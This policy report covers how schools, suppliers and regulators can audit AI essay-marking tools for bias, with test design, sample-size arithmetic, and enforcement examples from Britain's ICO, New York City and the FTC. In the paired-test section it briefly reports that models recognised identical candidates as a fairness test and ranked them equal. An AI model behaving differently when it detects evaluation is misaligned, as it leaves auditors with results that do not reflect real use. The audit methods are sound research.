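### State rules, model policies and shared checks

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that each state write one checklist and one set of contract clauses for all its districts. Before using a high-risk tool, a district would have to publish an impact assessment with independent test results and a summary for parents. Suppliers could apply to have their products added to a state-approved list. Districts could still buy unlisted products, but only after doing a full review themselves, so listing would save work for both districts and suppliers. The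 state would also help small suppliers with the paperwork.

ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026), a draft law from an American education policy group, puts more of the duty on suppliers. They would have to complete an impact assessment before release and update it every year, track bias and error rates, and report serious safety or privacy incidents within 72 hours. However, the draft sets no limit on bias and covers only tools that teach students directly, so it would not apply to a marking tool that only teachers use. Reviews for the state's list of products would have to cover privacy, fit with teaching and accessibility, so a tool could join the list without anyone comparing its results between groups.

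Campaigners have also written ready-made policies for school boards to adopt. Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026) bars student use of generative AI with two exceptions, and accompanies a call for a five-year national pause. Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, written with Fairplay and a research institute, is meant to follow such a pause and would let a district approve a tool only on independent evidence of safety, privacy and effectiveness. Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' group, would instead require schools to send parents a yearly list of every approved AI tool and get their consent before a child uses one. The yearly list would help anyone checking for bias. Consent would protect less against bias, because parents cannot see how a tool treats other people's children, and those who read little English may struggle with the notice.

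Small districts gain most from sharing checks. Burch and colleagues suggest that county offices and regional service agencies run the yearly comparisons for districts that lack the staff. If 30 districts shared the double-marking of 1,000 essays, each would contribute about 11 hours. Sharing also solves the problem of small samples, since 80 schools with a dozen second-language writers each have almost 1,000 in total. In New York State, a regional agency near Buffalo, Erie 1 BOCES, has already negotiated a data protection agreement with Google that other districts can sign up to. The agency could also negotiate the right to test for bias.

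### What a buyer can enforce

Under the four-part test of enforceability, a contract with the five clauses has a clear duty-holder because it binds the supplier directly, which discrimination law seldom does. The limit on false fails makes the requirement checkable. The district has access to the tool but often lacks the staff to test it, so a regional agency may have to do the checking. The consequence of a breach is serious for a supplier that depends on the district's money but slight for Google. Parents usually can't enforce a contract they did not sign, so the district should also have to publish the test results. Otherwise it could quietly ignore a bad result.

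Los Angeles's block is easy to enforce on district accounts, where the filter detects and stops breaches. New York's grading ban is clear about who must comply and what it requires, but Chalkbeat found no clear enforcement mechanism in the city's policy, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani conceded that much of the work would fall to schools and classrooms. A principal could start by asking teachers to explain the marks on a few essays.

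ERMA passes all four parts for privacy: the supplier signs the agreement, state law sets the standard, officials review the tool, and schools may not use it with students without approval. The city could add a comparison between groups to the same review but has not announced a date.

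## Carrying out a fairness audit and repeating it as the tool changes

New York City checks the privacy of every tool its schools use with students, but it lacks the capacity to check for bias. A basic check for bias is fairly cheap, since a paired test of a marking tool needs a few hundred essays and a modest sum in computing fees. Designing the test well is harder, and a poorly designed test can miss real bias or produce a false finding of bias. Much of the recent research on audit methods comes from medicine and hiring. It applies to marking because auditors in all three fields have to find out whether a model's answer depends on who the person is, even though the answer also varies for other reasons.

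### Fixing the use, the groups and the essays

An audit starts with a written description of what it covers. For the geography marker, that means the version of the tool, the age group, the mark scheme, the student data the school's systems pass to the tool, and whether a teacher reviews each mark. The auditor should also write down the measure, the limit and the method of analysis before seeing any marks, so that nobody can choose flattering ones afterwards. Sunkavalli (2026) did this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of 12 AI essay markers, and reported failed predictions as prominently as those that held.

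The audit should compare groups that the institution teaches and that earlier evidence gives reason to worry about. A marking tool for a typical English secondary school might need comparisons by first language, sex, ethnicity and disability. Combinations of these characteristics matter too. When Zhao and colleagues gave AI tutors only a student's name, changing both the sex and the ethnicity that the name signalled usually produced larger gaps than changing only one. Each added comparison requires more essays, so the auditor has to choose which ones to include.

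The essays should be real student work on the subject and at the age in question, and they should range from very weak to very strong. On two of four sets of American essays, Sunkavalli's markers tended to score weak essays too high and strong ones too low, compared with trained human markers. If second-language writers' essays cluster at one end of the scale, this tendency alone produces a gap between groups, and a sample of middling essays would not reveal it.

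The essays should also be unpublished if possible, since a model may have been trained on a public collection. Sunkavalli checked for this by giving each model the opening of an essay and comparing the continuation with the original, and found no sign of memorisation.

### Building the pairs

Many auditors use a name to signal a student's group, because names are easy to swap. But names are poor stand-ins for groups, because they also hint at social class or foreign birth, and a model may not associate a name with the group the auditor intended. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, signalling race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. Some of these signals suggested that GPT-5.2 gave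 Black users more favourable legal advice, and others suggested the opposite. An auditor who had used only one kind of signal would have reported a confident conclusion that might have been wrong.

An audit of the geography marker therefore needs at least three kinds of pair. One adds whatever label the school's systems might send, such as "English as an additional language". Another changes the name, using several names for each group so that the effect of one unusual name is not mistaken for a group effect. The third corrects the grammar without changing the geography. For a tool that receives no names or labels, only the third kind resembles real use.

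The two versions must be the same in every other way, which is easy to get wrong. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that make decisions about invented patients. In their pilot, two results looked like bias until they noticed that one version of the request had extra wording. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage. When they reworded the instructions for part of the hiring test, Black applicants seemed to fare worse by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups had been given different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same ones.

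Two controls help to catch such mistakes. The auditor can submit some essays twice, unchanged, to see how much the marks differ by chance. The auditor can also subtract half a mark from one group's results and check that the analysis finds the gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran added a gap of 0.50 to their rankings, their method measured it as 0.48. It measured an added gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but with a margin of error that included zero, so the method could not reliably detect gaps that small.

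The auditor should submit the essays through the finished product, not the bare model behind it, using an ordinary school account. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared 24 configurations of 17 models on invented patients. The same reference patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's responses and 93% of another's. The differences between configurations were far larger than any between patients of different races or sexes, so a result for one configuration is weak evidence about another.

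Each essay also needs a fresh session unless teachers mark whole classes in one conversation. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) reports that keeping a continuous chat history changed a model's grades. Putting both versions of an essay in one request is worse. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models asked to rank candidates favoured whoever came first, an effect at least about as large as any effect of race they measured. When the candidates had identical applications, the models usually recognised the request as a fairness test and always ranked them equal. The auditor should therefore mix the test essays with ordinary work, in random order, and keep the two versions apart.

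### How many runs

A generative AI tool can give different answers to the same request. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), four OpenAI models each marked 23 students' programming homework five times. GPT-4.1 gave 15 of the students the same score every time. The newer GPT-5 did so for only three, and its scores for one student varied by five points. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports four rounds of marking on 435 exam scripts. About half the scripts got the same total out of 40 each time, and 23 students passed in some rounds and failed in others.

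This variation limits what an auditor can learn from counting changed results. Suppose a tool passes a borderline essay 50% of the time with no description of the student and 40% of the time when told that the student is learning English. If the auditor runs each version once, the results will differ half the time (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5). But two runs of the undescribed essay also differ half the time, so the auditor cannot tell this tool from an unbiased one by counting changed results. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general rule that a real effect adds only its square to the share of results that change, so a 10-point drop in the chance of passing adds about one point.

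An auditor can learn more from the direction of the changes. In this example, adding the description turns a pass into a fail for 30% of essays and a fail into a pass for 20%. Over 400 such essays, the auditor would expect about 120 changes against the student and 80 in the student's favour, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Limits on the share of marks that change are still useful for catching an erratic tool, but the test for bias should compare the two directions or the average marks.

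Auditors can reduce the variation by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness in its choice of words. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave identical decisions every time, but a model they reached over the internet still varied. Schools can rarely change this setting, so auditors should test the tool at the temperature schools get.

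Averaging several runs makes a mark more consistent, but the mark can still be wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that one model ranked 60 physics essays in much the same order each time, with a correlation of about 0.85 between runs, but its correlation with the human ranking was only about 0.1.

An audit of many essays needs only one run of each version to estimate the average gap, because random variation evens out across the essays. Judging a single essay takes many more runs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of AI brand recommendations, found that five runs had a median 43% chance of detecting even a large difference, and that ten runs had an 80% chance. A student who suspects that the geography marker penalises her grammar should probably submit the original and the corrected copy at least ten times each.

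### How many essays

The number of essays depends on the smallest gap worth finding and on how much the paired differences vary:

number of essays = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the paired differences)² ÷ (smallest gap worth finding)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a gap of the stated size if it exists. Suppose the differences between the two marks have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the auditor wants to detect an average gap of 0.1 mark. The auditor then needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² ÷ 0.1², or about 500 essays, each submitted under both descriptions.

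An audit with ten comparisons needs more essays. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a perfectly fair tool has a 40% chance of producing at least one. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the number of essays needed to about 850.

| Smallest average gap to detect, in marks | Essays for one comparison | Essays for each of ten comparisons |
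|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,010 | 3,410 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 850 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 215 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 95 |

A handful of pairs would be enough to detect a three-mark gap. Larger samples are needed to detect small average gaps, which can hide serious harm to a few students or move many across a grade boundary.

The standard deviation has to come from a trial run, and a very small trial can give a poor estimate. If the trial gives 0.8 but the true figure is 1.2, the audit needs about 1,130 essays instead of 500. When Bellibatlu and colleagues measured their system's variation on four cases and then on 16, the required sample rose from 184 to 289.

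When suitable essays are scarce, an auditor with enough budget for the extra computing can use fewer of them by repeating the runs. Suppose chance variation between runs accounts for 0.5 of the example's total variance of 0.64 (0.8²). Marking each version three times and averaging the marks cuts the variance to about 0.31 and the number of essays needed to about 240, but raises the number of requests from 1,000 to about 1,440.

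The computing is usually cheap. Marking 850 essays once with each of ten descriptions and once with no description produces 9,350 marks. At the 11 cents per student that *Beyond Unit Tests* reports for GPT-4.1, that would cost about $1,030. Auditing a tutoring tool costs more because each test is a whole conversation. Zhao and colleagues used 126,175 requests to test GPT-5-mini alone, on less than a third of their questions.

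These numbers are valid only if each essay is independent evidence. If all 500 essays answer the same question about floods, the audit shows only how the tool marks answers about floods. An auditor should spread the essays over many questions and treat each question, not each essay, as a unit when calculating the margin of error. Evaluators often get this wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the true margin of error is twice the reported one.

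### Groups too small to measure

Comparing false-fail rates between real groups takes more work than a paired test, because the essays differ and people must mark them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones. The 1,000 double-marked essays in the contract clause suggested earlier might include 400 good essays by first-language writers and 370 by second-language writers. If the tool wrongly fails 5% of the first group and 10% of the second, an audit of that size has only about a 75% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

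A single school can do much less because its sample is small. If it has 12 second-language writers whose essays deserved to pass, a tool that wrongly fails 22% of such essays would still pass all 12 about one time in 20. The school can pool its results with other schools, which a regional agency could arrange, or rely on paired tests.

Neither solution works well for rare groups such as blind students, who may number a few dozen in a whole region. A specialist teacher should read every mark and comment that the tool produced for these students. The audit should list the groups it could not measure, so that nobody assumes the tool was found to be fair to them.

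### Rating comments blind

A marking tool's scores need no further interpretation, but someone has to judge its comments. The auditor draws a random sample of pairs, shuffles the comments, removes the student descriptions and gives each comment to two teachers. Rating 200 pairs at three minutes a comment takes about 40 hours of teachers' time. A word count needs a larger sample. Tan and colleagues found that their lists of distinctive words became stable only after about 300 essays for each description.

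An AI judge can rate thousands of comments, but it may itself be biased. Suppose 20% of the tool's comments are poor for both first- and second-language writers, and the judge identifies all of them. It also wrongly rates as poor 4% of the good comments to first-language writers and 10% of the good comments to second-language writers. The judge would then report 23% poor comments for the first group and 28% for the second, although the tool served both equally well. Overall agreement between the judge and teachers would still be high and would not reveal this error, so the auditor should calculate agreement separately for each group.

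The judge's strictness matters as well. Sunkavalli's 12 AI markers had similar correlations with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but their average marks for the same Brazilian essays differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000. An auditor who changes judges halfway through, or uses different judges for different groups, could create a similar gap. Scoring each quality in a separate request also helps. For six of the markers, it roughly halved the tendency for one overall impression to affect every score.

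### Reporting the result

An audit report should give the size of each gap with its margin of error, the variation between identical runs, and the smallest gap the test could have found. It should also name the tool's version, settings and test dates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the margin from the difference on each question when both sides of a comparison get the same questions, as in a paired test.

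The most common misreading is to treat "no significant difference" as proof of fairness. Young and Matthews found no significant difference by race or sex in their main tests. For pain scores, they could show that any difference was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. For decisions on strong opioids, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in their first study, and they describe that result as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

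Suppose the geography marker wrongly fails 20 of 400 good essays by first-language writers and 30 of 370 by second-language writers. The gap is about three percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the true gap could be as large as 6.6 points. The contract allows only five. The supplier could truthfully tell the district that the audit found no significant difference, even though the audit did not show compliance.

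A rule can settle this in advance by defining three outcomes. The tool passes if the whole range of plausible gaps lies below the limit, and fails if the whole range lies above it. Otherwise the supplier pays for more essays, and the institution uses the tool only for practice work until the result is clear. The tool described earlier, which wrongly failed 5% of one group and 15% of the other, would fail the audit because its range runs from about 5.7 to 14 points. This approach gives suppliers a reason to pay for large samples, whereas they would benefit from small samples if only statistically significant differences were penalized.

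### Who should carry it out

The supplier, its customers and an independent body can each run this test, but with different access and different incentives.

| Auditor | Access | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Instructions, logs and marks from every customer, but seldom students' groups | Lowest for each test, and the supplier can build it into every release | A bad result loses sales |
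| Institution or group of institutions | The tool as staff use it, teachers' corrections and students' records | Staff time, which small institutions lack | The people who chose the tool may not want to find fault with it |
| Independent body | Whatever the contract or the law grants | Highest, since it must learn the tool and find its own essays | Depends on who chooses and pays it |

An auditor with only a normal account can run every kind of paired test, measure how much the marks vary, and compare the tool's marks with human ones on essays the auditor supplies. A supplier therefore cannot reasonably claim that bias is impossible to check because the model belongs to someone else. However, the auditor cannot see which model is running, whether the supplier changed it during the test, or whether real requests carry data that the test requests lacked. A supplier could also give a known auditor's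 account a better model.

The auditor can answer most of those questions from the logs. They show which version produced each mark, what student data was sent with each essay, and how often teachers corrected the result. The auditor can also use them to check that the test account got the same model as everyone else.

Seeing the tool's hidden instructions helps an auditor explain a gap. If the geography marker's instructions include "reward clear expression", that phrase may be lowering second-language writers' marks. The auditor can delete it and have the tool mark the same essays again. If the gap closes, the supplier knows what caused it and how to fix it.

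The supplier should test every release, because nobody else can do so before it affects students. An independent auditor should repeat the main tests each year with essays that the supplier has never seen. The auditor is less independent if the supplier chooses them and can withhold the report, so a regulator or a group of districts should appoint the auditor, and the supplier should contribute to the fee. An institution that can't afford an audit can still submit 55 pairs of essays to the tool, which is enough to detect an average gap of 0.3 marks.

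### When the model changes

An audit describes a tool as it was on the day of the test. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian practice essays, and the average mark changed in every case. The smallest change was a fall of 19 points out of 1,000, and the largest was a fall of 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

Suppose an official body certifies the geography marker in September, when it runs on Sonnet 4.5, and the supplier moves to Sonnet 4.6 in November. A drop of the same proportion would take 2.7 marks off the average essay, which is marked out of 20. The certificate might be valid for another two years, but the evidence for it would come from a version of the marker that schools no longer use. Sunkavalli didn't compare groups of students, so the study does not show how much a gap between groups would change. Extra training did change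 such gaps in one of Zhao and colleagues' tutors.

Suppliers cannot always avoid changing models. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider of Sonnet 4 restricted access to it as an outdated model, so the study has no English results for it. A newer model is not necessarily safer for marking, either. GPT-5, for example, scored homework erratically.

A certificate should therefore name the model, its version, the marking instructions and the settings, and should lapse when any of them changes. The supplier could renew it by repeating the paired tests on the new version, which might take a few days if the essays and human marks exist. A new subject, age group or feed of student data should require a test even if the model stays the same. England's standards call for tests of new versions only to ensure "safety compliance", which a supplier could read as excluding fairness.

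A model developer can update a model without changing its name, so some changes come without notice. The easiest safeguard is for the institution or supplier to re-mark a fixed set of essays regularly. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would give at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five version changes, and that detecting the smallest change would take about 100. A school that runs the check weekly, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, can expect about two false alarms in a 38-week year, so it should repeat the check before acting on an alarm.

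A fixed set of essays shows when a marker has become stricter with everyone, but not when it has become stricter only with second-language writers, so the set should also include matched pairs of essays. The test essays should stay secret.

### Logs, complaints and appeals

Tests use essays that the auditor chose, so they may miss faults that appear when real students write something unexpected. A useful log records each mark, the tool's version, the data sent with the essay, and the teacher's final mark. If a later test finds a fault, the institution can use the log to identify the affected work. The Department for Education's logging standard does not cover a marking tool that only teachers use, so the contract has to require the log and specify how long the supplier keeps it. A sensible minimum is to keep it until the deadline for appeals has passed.

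Institutions also need a way to share what they find. If one school discovers that the geography marker treats "the rain go quick" as an error of geography, every other customer has the same problem. A contract can require the supplier to tell all its customers about any confirmed gap above the limit. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties begin, providers will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a marking tool could qualify.

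Complaints are a poor way to discover bias because a student sees only her own mark. Parents who read little English are also less likely to complain, and the tool may be marking down their children in particular. A school that counts complaints could therefore wrongly conclude that the tool is hardest on the children of confident families. It should also re-mark a random sample of work from students who did not complain, and compare how often the mark changes in each group.

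When a student appeals, the second marker should see the essay and the mark scheme but neither the first mark nor the tool's comments, because an appeal is worth little if the reviewer starts from the tool's mark. If the new mark is higher because the tool penalised something outside the mark scheme, the school should correct the mark and check whether the tool made the same error on other students' work. The complaints procedure in England's standards is a way to escalate safety issues, and a supplier's help desk may not recognise an unfair mark as a safety issue.

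University students in England and Wales can take unresolved complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which cannot overturn academic judgement. A student whose lecturer approved an AI mark within seconds could argue that nobody had exercised any academic judgement. Students accused on the basis of an AI detector need a similar safeguard. They should see the score, the detector's name and version, and its false-positive rate for students like them, and have the chance to show drafts or discuss the work in person.

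### Testing without breaking data protection law

Comparing false-fail rates by ethnicity or disability requires data that British and EU law specially protects. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 permits organisations to use data on ethnicity and health to monitor whether they treat groups equally, though some institutions assume that they can't use it at all. To use it this way, an organisation must have a written policy and must not cause substantial damage or distress. It must stop using a person's data if that person objects in writing, and it must not use the data to make decisions about individuals.

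A school can use disability records to discover that the geography marker fails too many disabled students, but under the provision's last condition it can't then use those records to raise a particular student's mark. It can instead have teachers re-mark everyone's essays without knowing who is disabled, which is also fairer.

In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act gives suppliers and institutions a similar permission. In the United States, the main student privacy law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act. It lets schools share records without parents' consent with, for example, contractors that work for the school under its direct control and organisations that carry out studies for the school to improve teaching. American public schools already collect data on race, disability and English-learner status for government reports, so the data usually exist.

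Auditors can also reduce or avoid the use of such data:

- Paired tests need no information about the real writers. The auditor adds the label or changes the wording, so these tests should come first.
- Some public essay collections include the writers' backgrounds, as the one that Tan and colleagues used does. They suit a first check, though a model may have seen the essays before.
- Volunteers can write essays for the audit and state their own ethnicity or disability, with parents' consent where needed. This is slow and expensive, and volunteers may not write like students in a classroom.
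- The school can make the comparison itself and send out only totals.

Publishing totals for small groups can reveal who the students are. If a school reported that the tool wrongly failed one of its two blind students, everyone there would know who it was. Schools usually hide small numbers for this reason, but if 80 schools each hide every figure below ten, almost nothing will be left to add up. A regional agency can solve this by collecting the small figures in confidence and publishing only the combined result.

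Guessing students' ethnicity from their names is the weakest alternative. The guesses will be wrong for many students, including those with mixed heritage or adoptive parents, and the errors will make any real gap harder to detect. Guessing may not avoid the legal difficulty either, since regulators can treat a deliberate guess about someone's ethnic origin as specially protected data.

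## Enforcing one standard across many suppliers

An audit can show that a marking tool is unfair to second-language writers, but the supplier may ignore the result, and rival tools may have the same fault. To enforce one standard across a market, a regulator must find breaches, order fixes and treat competing companies alike. No education regulator appears to have done this yet for bias in AI tools. The nearest precedents are a British audit programme on data protection, a New York City law on hiring software, and US action against the maker of an AI detector.

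### Britain's audits of education technology companies

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, audited 28 suppliers during 2024 and 2025 and published the combined findings in *Edtech examined* in June 2026. The audits covered widely used products, such as pupil record systems, behaviour trackers and classroom apps. By the suppliers' own estimates, the record systems were in more than 85% of UK schools. Auditors watched product demonstrations, read contracts and risk assessments, and questioned staff, according to *Edtech* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve. They made 596 recommendations, about 21 for each supplier, and the suppliers accepted 98% of them.

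Most of the failings started with suppliers misunderstanding their legal role. Data protection law distinguishes a processor, which handles data on a school's instructions, from a controller, which decides how and why to use the data and has more duties. Most suppliers thought they were only processors, but many also used pupils' data to develop products or train AI features, which made them controllers for those uses. The table gives the main failings, with figures from Leiu's *ICO spotlight on Edtech* and Turner's *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children’s Data*.

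| Failing | Share of suppliers |
|---|---|
| Did not recognise that they were controllers for some uses of pupils' data | Almost 70% |
| Could not show that schools or pupils had authorised their extra uses | About 70% |
| Had contracts with schools that lacked required detail | About 70% |
| Gave privacy information that was too vague | About 80% |
| Had never assessed the data protection risks | Over 40% |
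| Made no meaningful checks on their subcontractors | About half |
| Could not show how they had built children's privacy into the design | Nearly 80% |

Some suppliers learned only during the audit that a subcontractor's terms allowed it to keep children's data for AI training, according to Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection*. A supplier that has not read its subcontractor's terms probably won't notice when the subcontractor changes its model either.

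The ICO's audits did not measure bias or cover generative AI assistants. The ICO received no evidence of actual harm to children, but its auditors did not compare marks or comments between groups, so the lack of evidence does not rule out unequal treatment. Some classroom apps collected pupils' gender, ethnicity, health conditions and languages, and some made those fields compulsory. This bears on fairness because a tool that receives such details can treat pupils differently based on them.

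The ICO did not name the suppliers. In June 2025 it had already refused an information request for the names of companies it audited in 2024 (ICO, *IC-393131-T1Y4*, 2025). The suppliers had volunteered, and each received its own confidential report, according to Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit*. The Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it an offence for the ICO's staff to disclose, without lawful authority, what they learn about an identifiable business. Naming the companies might have discouraged others from volunteering.

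Anonymity left schools with little they could act on. In Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*, Jen Persson of the campaign group Defend Digital Me said schools would be "none the wiser" about which products had been breaking the law. The ICO could have imposed an audit instead under the same Act. It used that power on the Department for Education and published the main findings under the department's name in 2020, but most of its audits are consensual.

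Since the report, the ICO has been following up the 12 suppliers with the highest risks, for up to 12 months, to get evidence that they have made the changes. This follow-up matters more than the 98% figure, because a supplier can accept a recommendation without acting on it. Outsiders can't yet tell how many of the 596 changes the suppliers have made. In *Five years of the Children's Code*, the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation asks the ICO to be clear about what it finds, what it tells companies to change, and whether they have done so.

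The government also plans to introduce a statutory code on children's data in educational technology through secondary legislation. The code would probably work like the ICO's existing codes, which courts must take into account in relevant cases and the ICO must have regard to when it enforces the law. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) explains these duties for a separate code on AI. The education code could cover bias, because data protection law requires organisations to use personal data fairly, and the ICO's guidance treats unjustified harm to people as unfair. But unless the code sets out a test and a limit, inspectors will face the same difficulty as with "sufficient" testing in the ministry's standards.

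### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144, New York City's rule on hiring software, is closer to a fairness rule for AI. Few employers appear to have published the yearly bias audits or the notices to applicants that it has required since July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits (from fewer than 5% of the employers) and 13 notices to applicants.

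The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer can decide that its software falls outside the law's narrow definition, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found that auditors struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor.

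The agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law also found few breaches. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The agency had found one breach among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among the same companies (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI (comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). It has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

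An education regulator could avoid the worst of these problems by requiring every supplier to file either the results for each group of students or a signed explanation of why the rule does not apply. A supplier that filed nothing would then be in breach, and an inspector could check any explanation filed for a product that obviously marks essays.

The regulator should also place the duty to audit on the supplier. New York gave it to employers, who, like schools, often know little about the software they rent. A single audit of a marking tool can protect students in every school that buys the tool, provided that the audit covers the version that schools use. Suppliers are also easier to identify in education, because a regulator can check public schools' purchasing records, while private employers do not have to open theirs.

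Complaints can't make up for weak checks, because rejected applicants often don't know that a tool scored them. New York's penalties are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a long breach could become expensive, but only if the agency finds it.

### The Workado order

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC reaches settlement over generative AI detection claims*. An FTC official compared the product to "a coin toss". Workado claimed to have trained the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only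 academic writing.

The FTC proposed a settlement with Workado in April 2025 and made it final that August. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for several years (Goodman and Metrey, 2025, *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*). The FTC's summary of the terms includes no fine or refund, but a company that breaks such an order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

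The FTC's action over a company's advertising for its AI detector was simpler than enforcing a fairness rule, because the agency only had to compare the advertisement with the evidence. It did not need to decide how accurate a detector should be or who had suffered from its mistakes. But the order binds only that company, does not take the detector off the market, and does not help a student who has already failed a course because of it. A supplier can also avoid such an action by making no claims. And a truthful claim can hide unequal treatment, since a detector that is right 98% of the time overall could still wrongly accuse second-language writers several times as often as others.

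The test figures are also of little use to schools. If Workado's model was built for academic writing, it may have done better on student essays than on blog posts. The 53% does not show how the model classified writing by English learners. Schools need results for their own kind of text and their own students.

If a school district asks a supplier in writing how often its AI detector wrongly flags English learners' work, the supplier has to give a figure, admit that it has none or refuse to answer. A false figure would be a misleading claim that a consumer agency or a court could test. A ministry could go further and forbid suppliers to advertise a tool as fair unless they have test results for each student group on the version being sold.

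### Responsibility for a rented model

When a marking tool is biased, its supplier can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame the supplier's instructions. The ICO dealt with a similar dispute by looking at what each company did with the data, whatever its contract said. A fairness rule can be just as direct by making the company that sells to the school responsible for the marks, wherever in the supply chain the error arose. The EU and England already place most of the responsibility on that company.

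Holding every supplier to one standard is fair only if suppliers can get information from developers. About 30% of the audited suppliers had not obtained proper authorisation for their subcontractors or had not told schools about changes. The Digital Futures Commission, a British research project on children's lives online, has called on the Department for Education to write standard clauses that schools can insert in their contracts. Those clauses could also require the supplier to name the model and version, and to pass on any notice of a change. A supplier has a better case when it negotiates with its developer if hundreds of customers are asking for the same thing.

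Small suppliers can run paired tests on their own products even when they rent the model, but they usually lack a set of essays with reliable human marks and someone who understands the statistics. The best remedy is a testing service run by the regulator, which could use the same kind of secret essay set as a certification scheme would. The supplier would connect its tool and get back the gap for each group.

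The service would need to limit how many times a supplier can test each release. A supplier that could test 50 slightly different sets of instructions would eventually find one that did well on the essays by luck. Allowing two attempts, with new essays for the second, would let suppliers fix real problems and make this kind of tuning difficult.

### Foreign suppliers and trade secrets

A regulator may have legal power over a foreign company and still struggle to use it. The ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it found that the ICO lacked jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the ICO did have jurisdiction and sent the case back. By then more than three years had passed since the fine, during which a marking tool could have gone through several versions.

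Regulators can act faster through a foreign supplier's customers. A ministry can tell schools to stop using the supplier's tool for marking, and a district can stop paying for it, without going to a foreign court. The EU AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they sell a high-risk system there, so that authorities have someone to contact. Foreign companies with large markets at stake may also cooperate. The ICO's scrutiny led to data protection changes or commitments from ten model developers, including China's DeepSeek and Canada's Cohere, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026).

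Trade secrecy is a weaker obstacle than suppliers suggest, because a regulator can run a paired test with an ordinary account. Where a regulator needs secret material, the confidentiality rule that kept the ICO's audited suppliers anonymous can help. Companies can give documents to ICO staff more safely because a leak would be a crime. A ministry's testing rules should promise to protect marking instructions, training data and code, but state from the start that the ministry will publish each product's name, the version tested and the gap for each group. If a supplier refuses access to material the regulator needs, the regulator should treat the refusal as a failed test, because otherwise the supplier with the worst results would have the most reason to refuse.

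### Late features and free chatbots

An approval can go out of date when a supplier adds AI to a product that schools already use. The ICO found that some suppliers had introduced AI functions without adequate safeguards or had switched new features on by default. The 5Rights Foundation stresses in *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children's data in education technology* that this was a particular problem where the AI came from another company.

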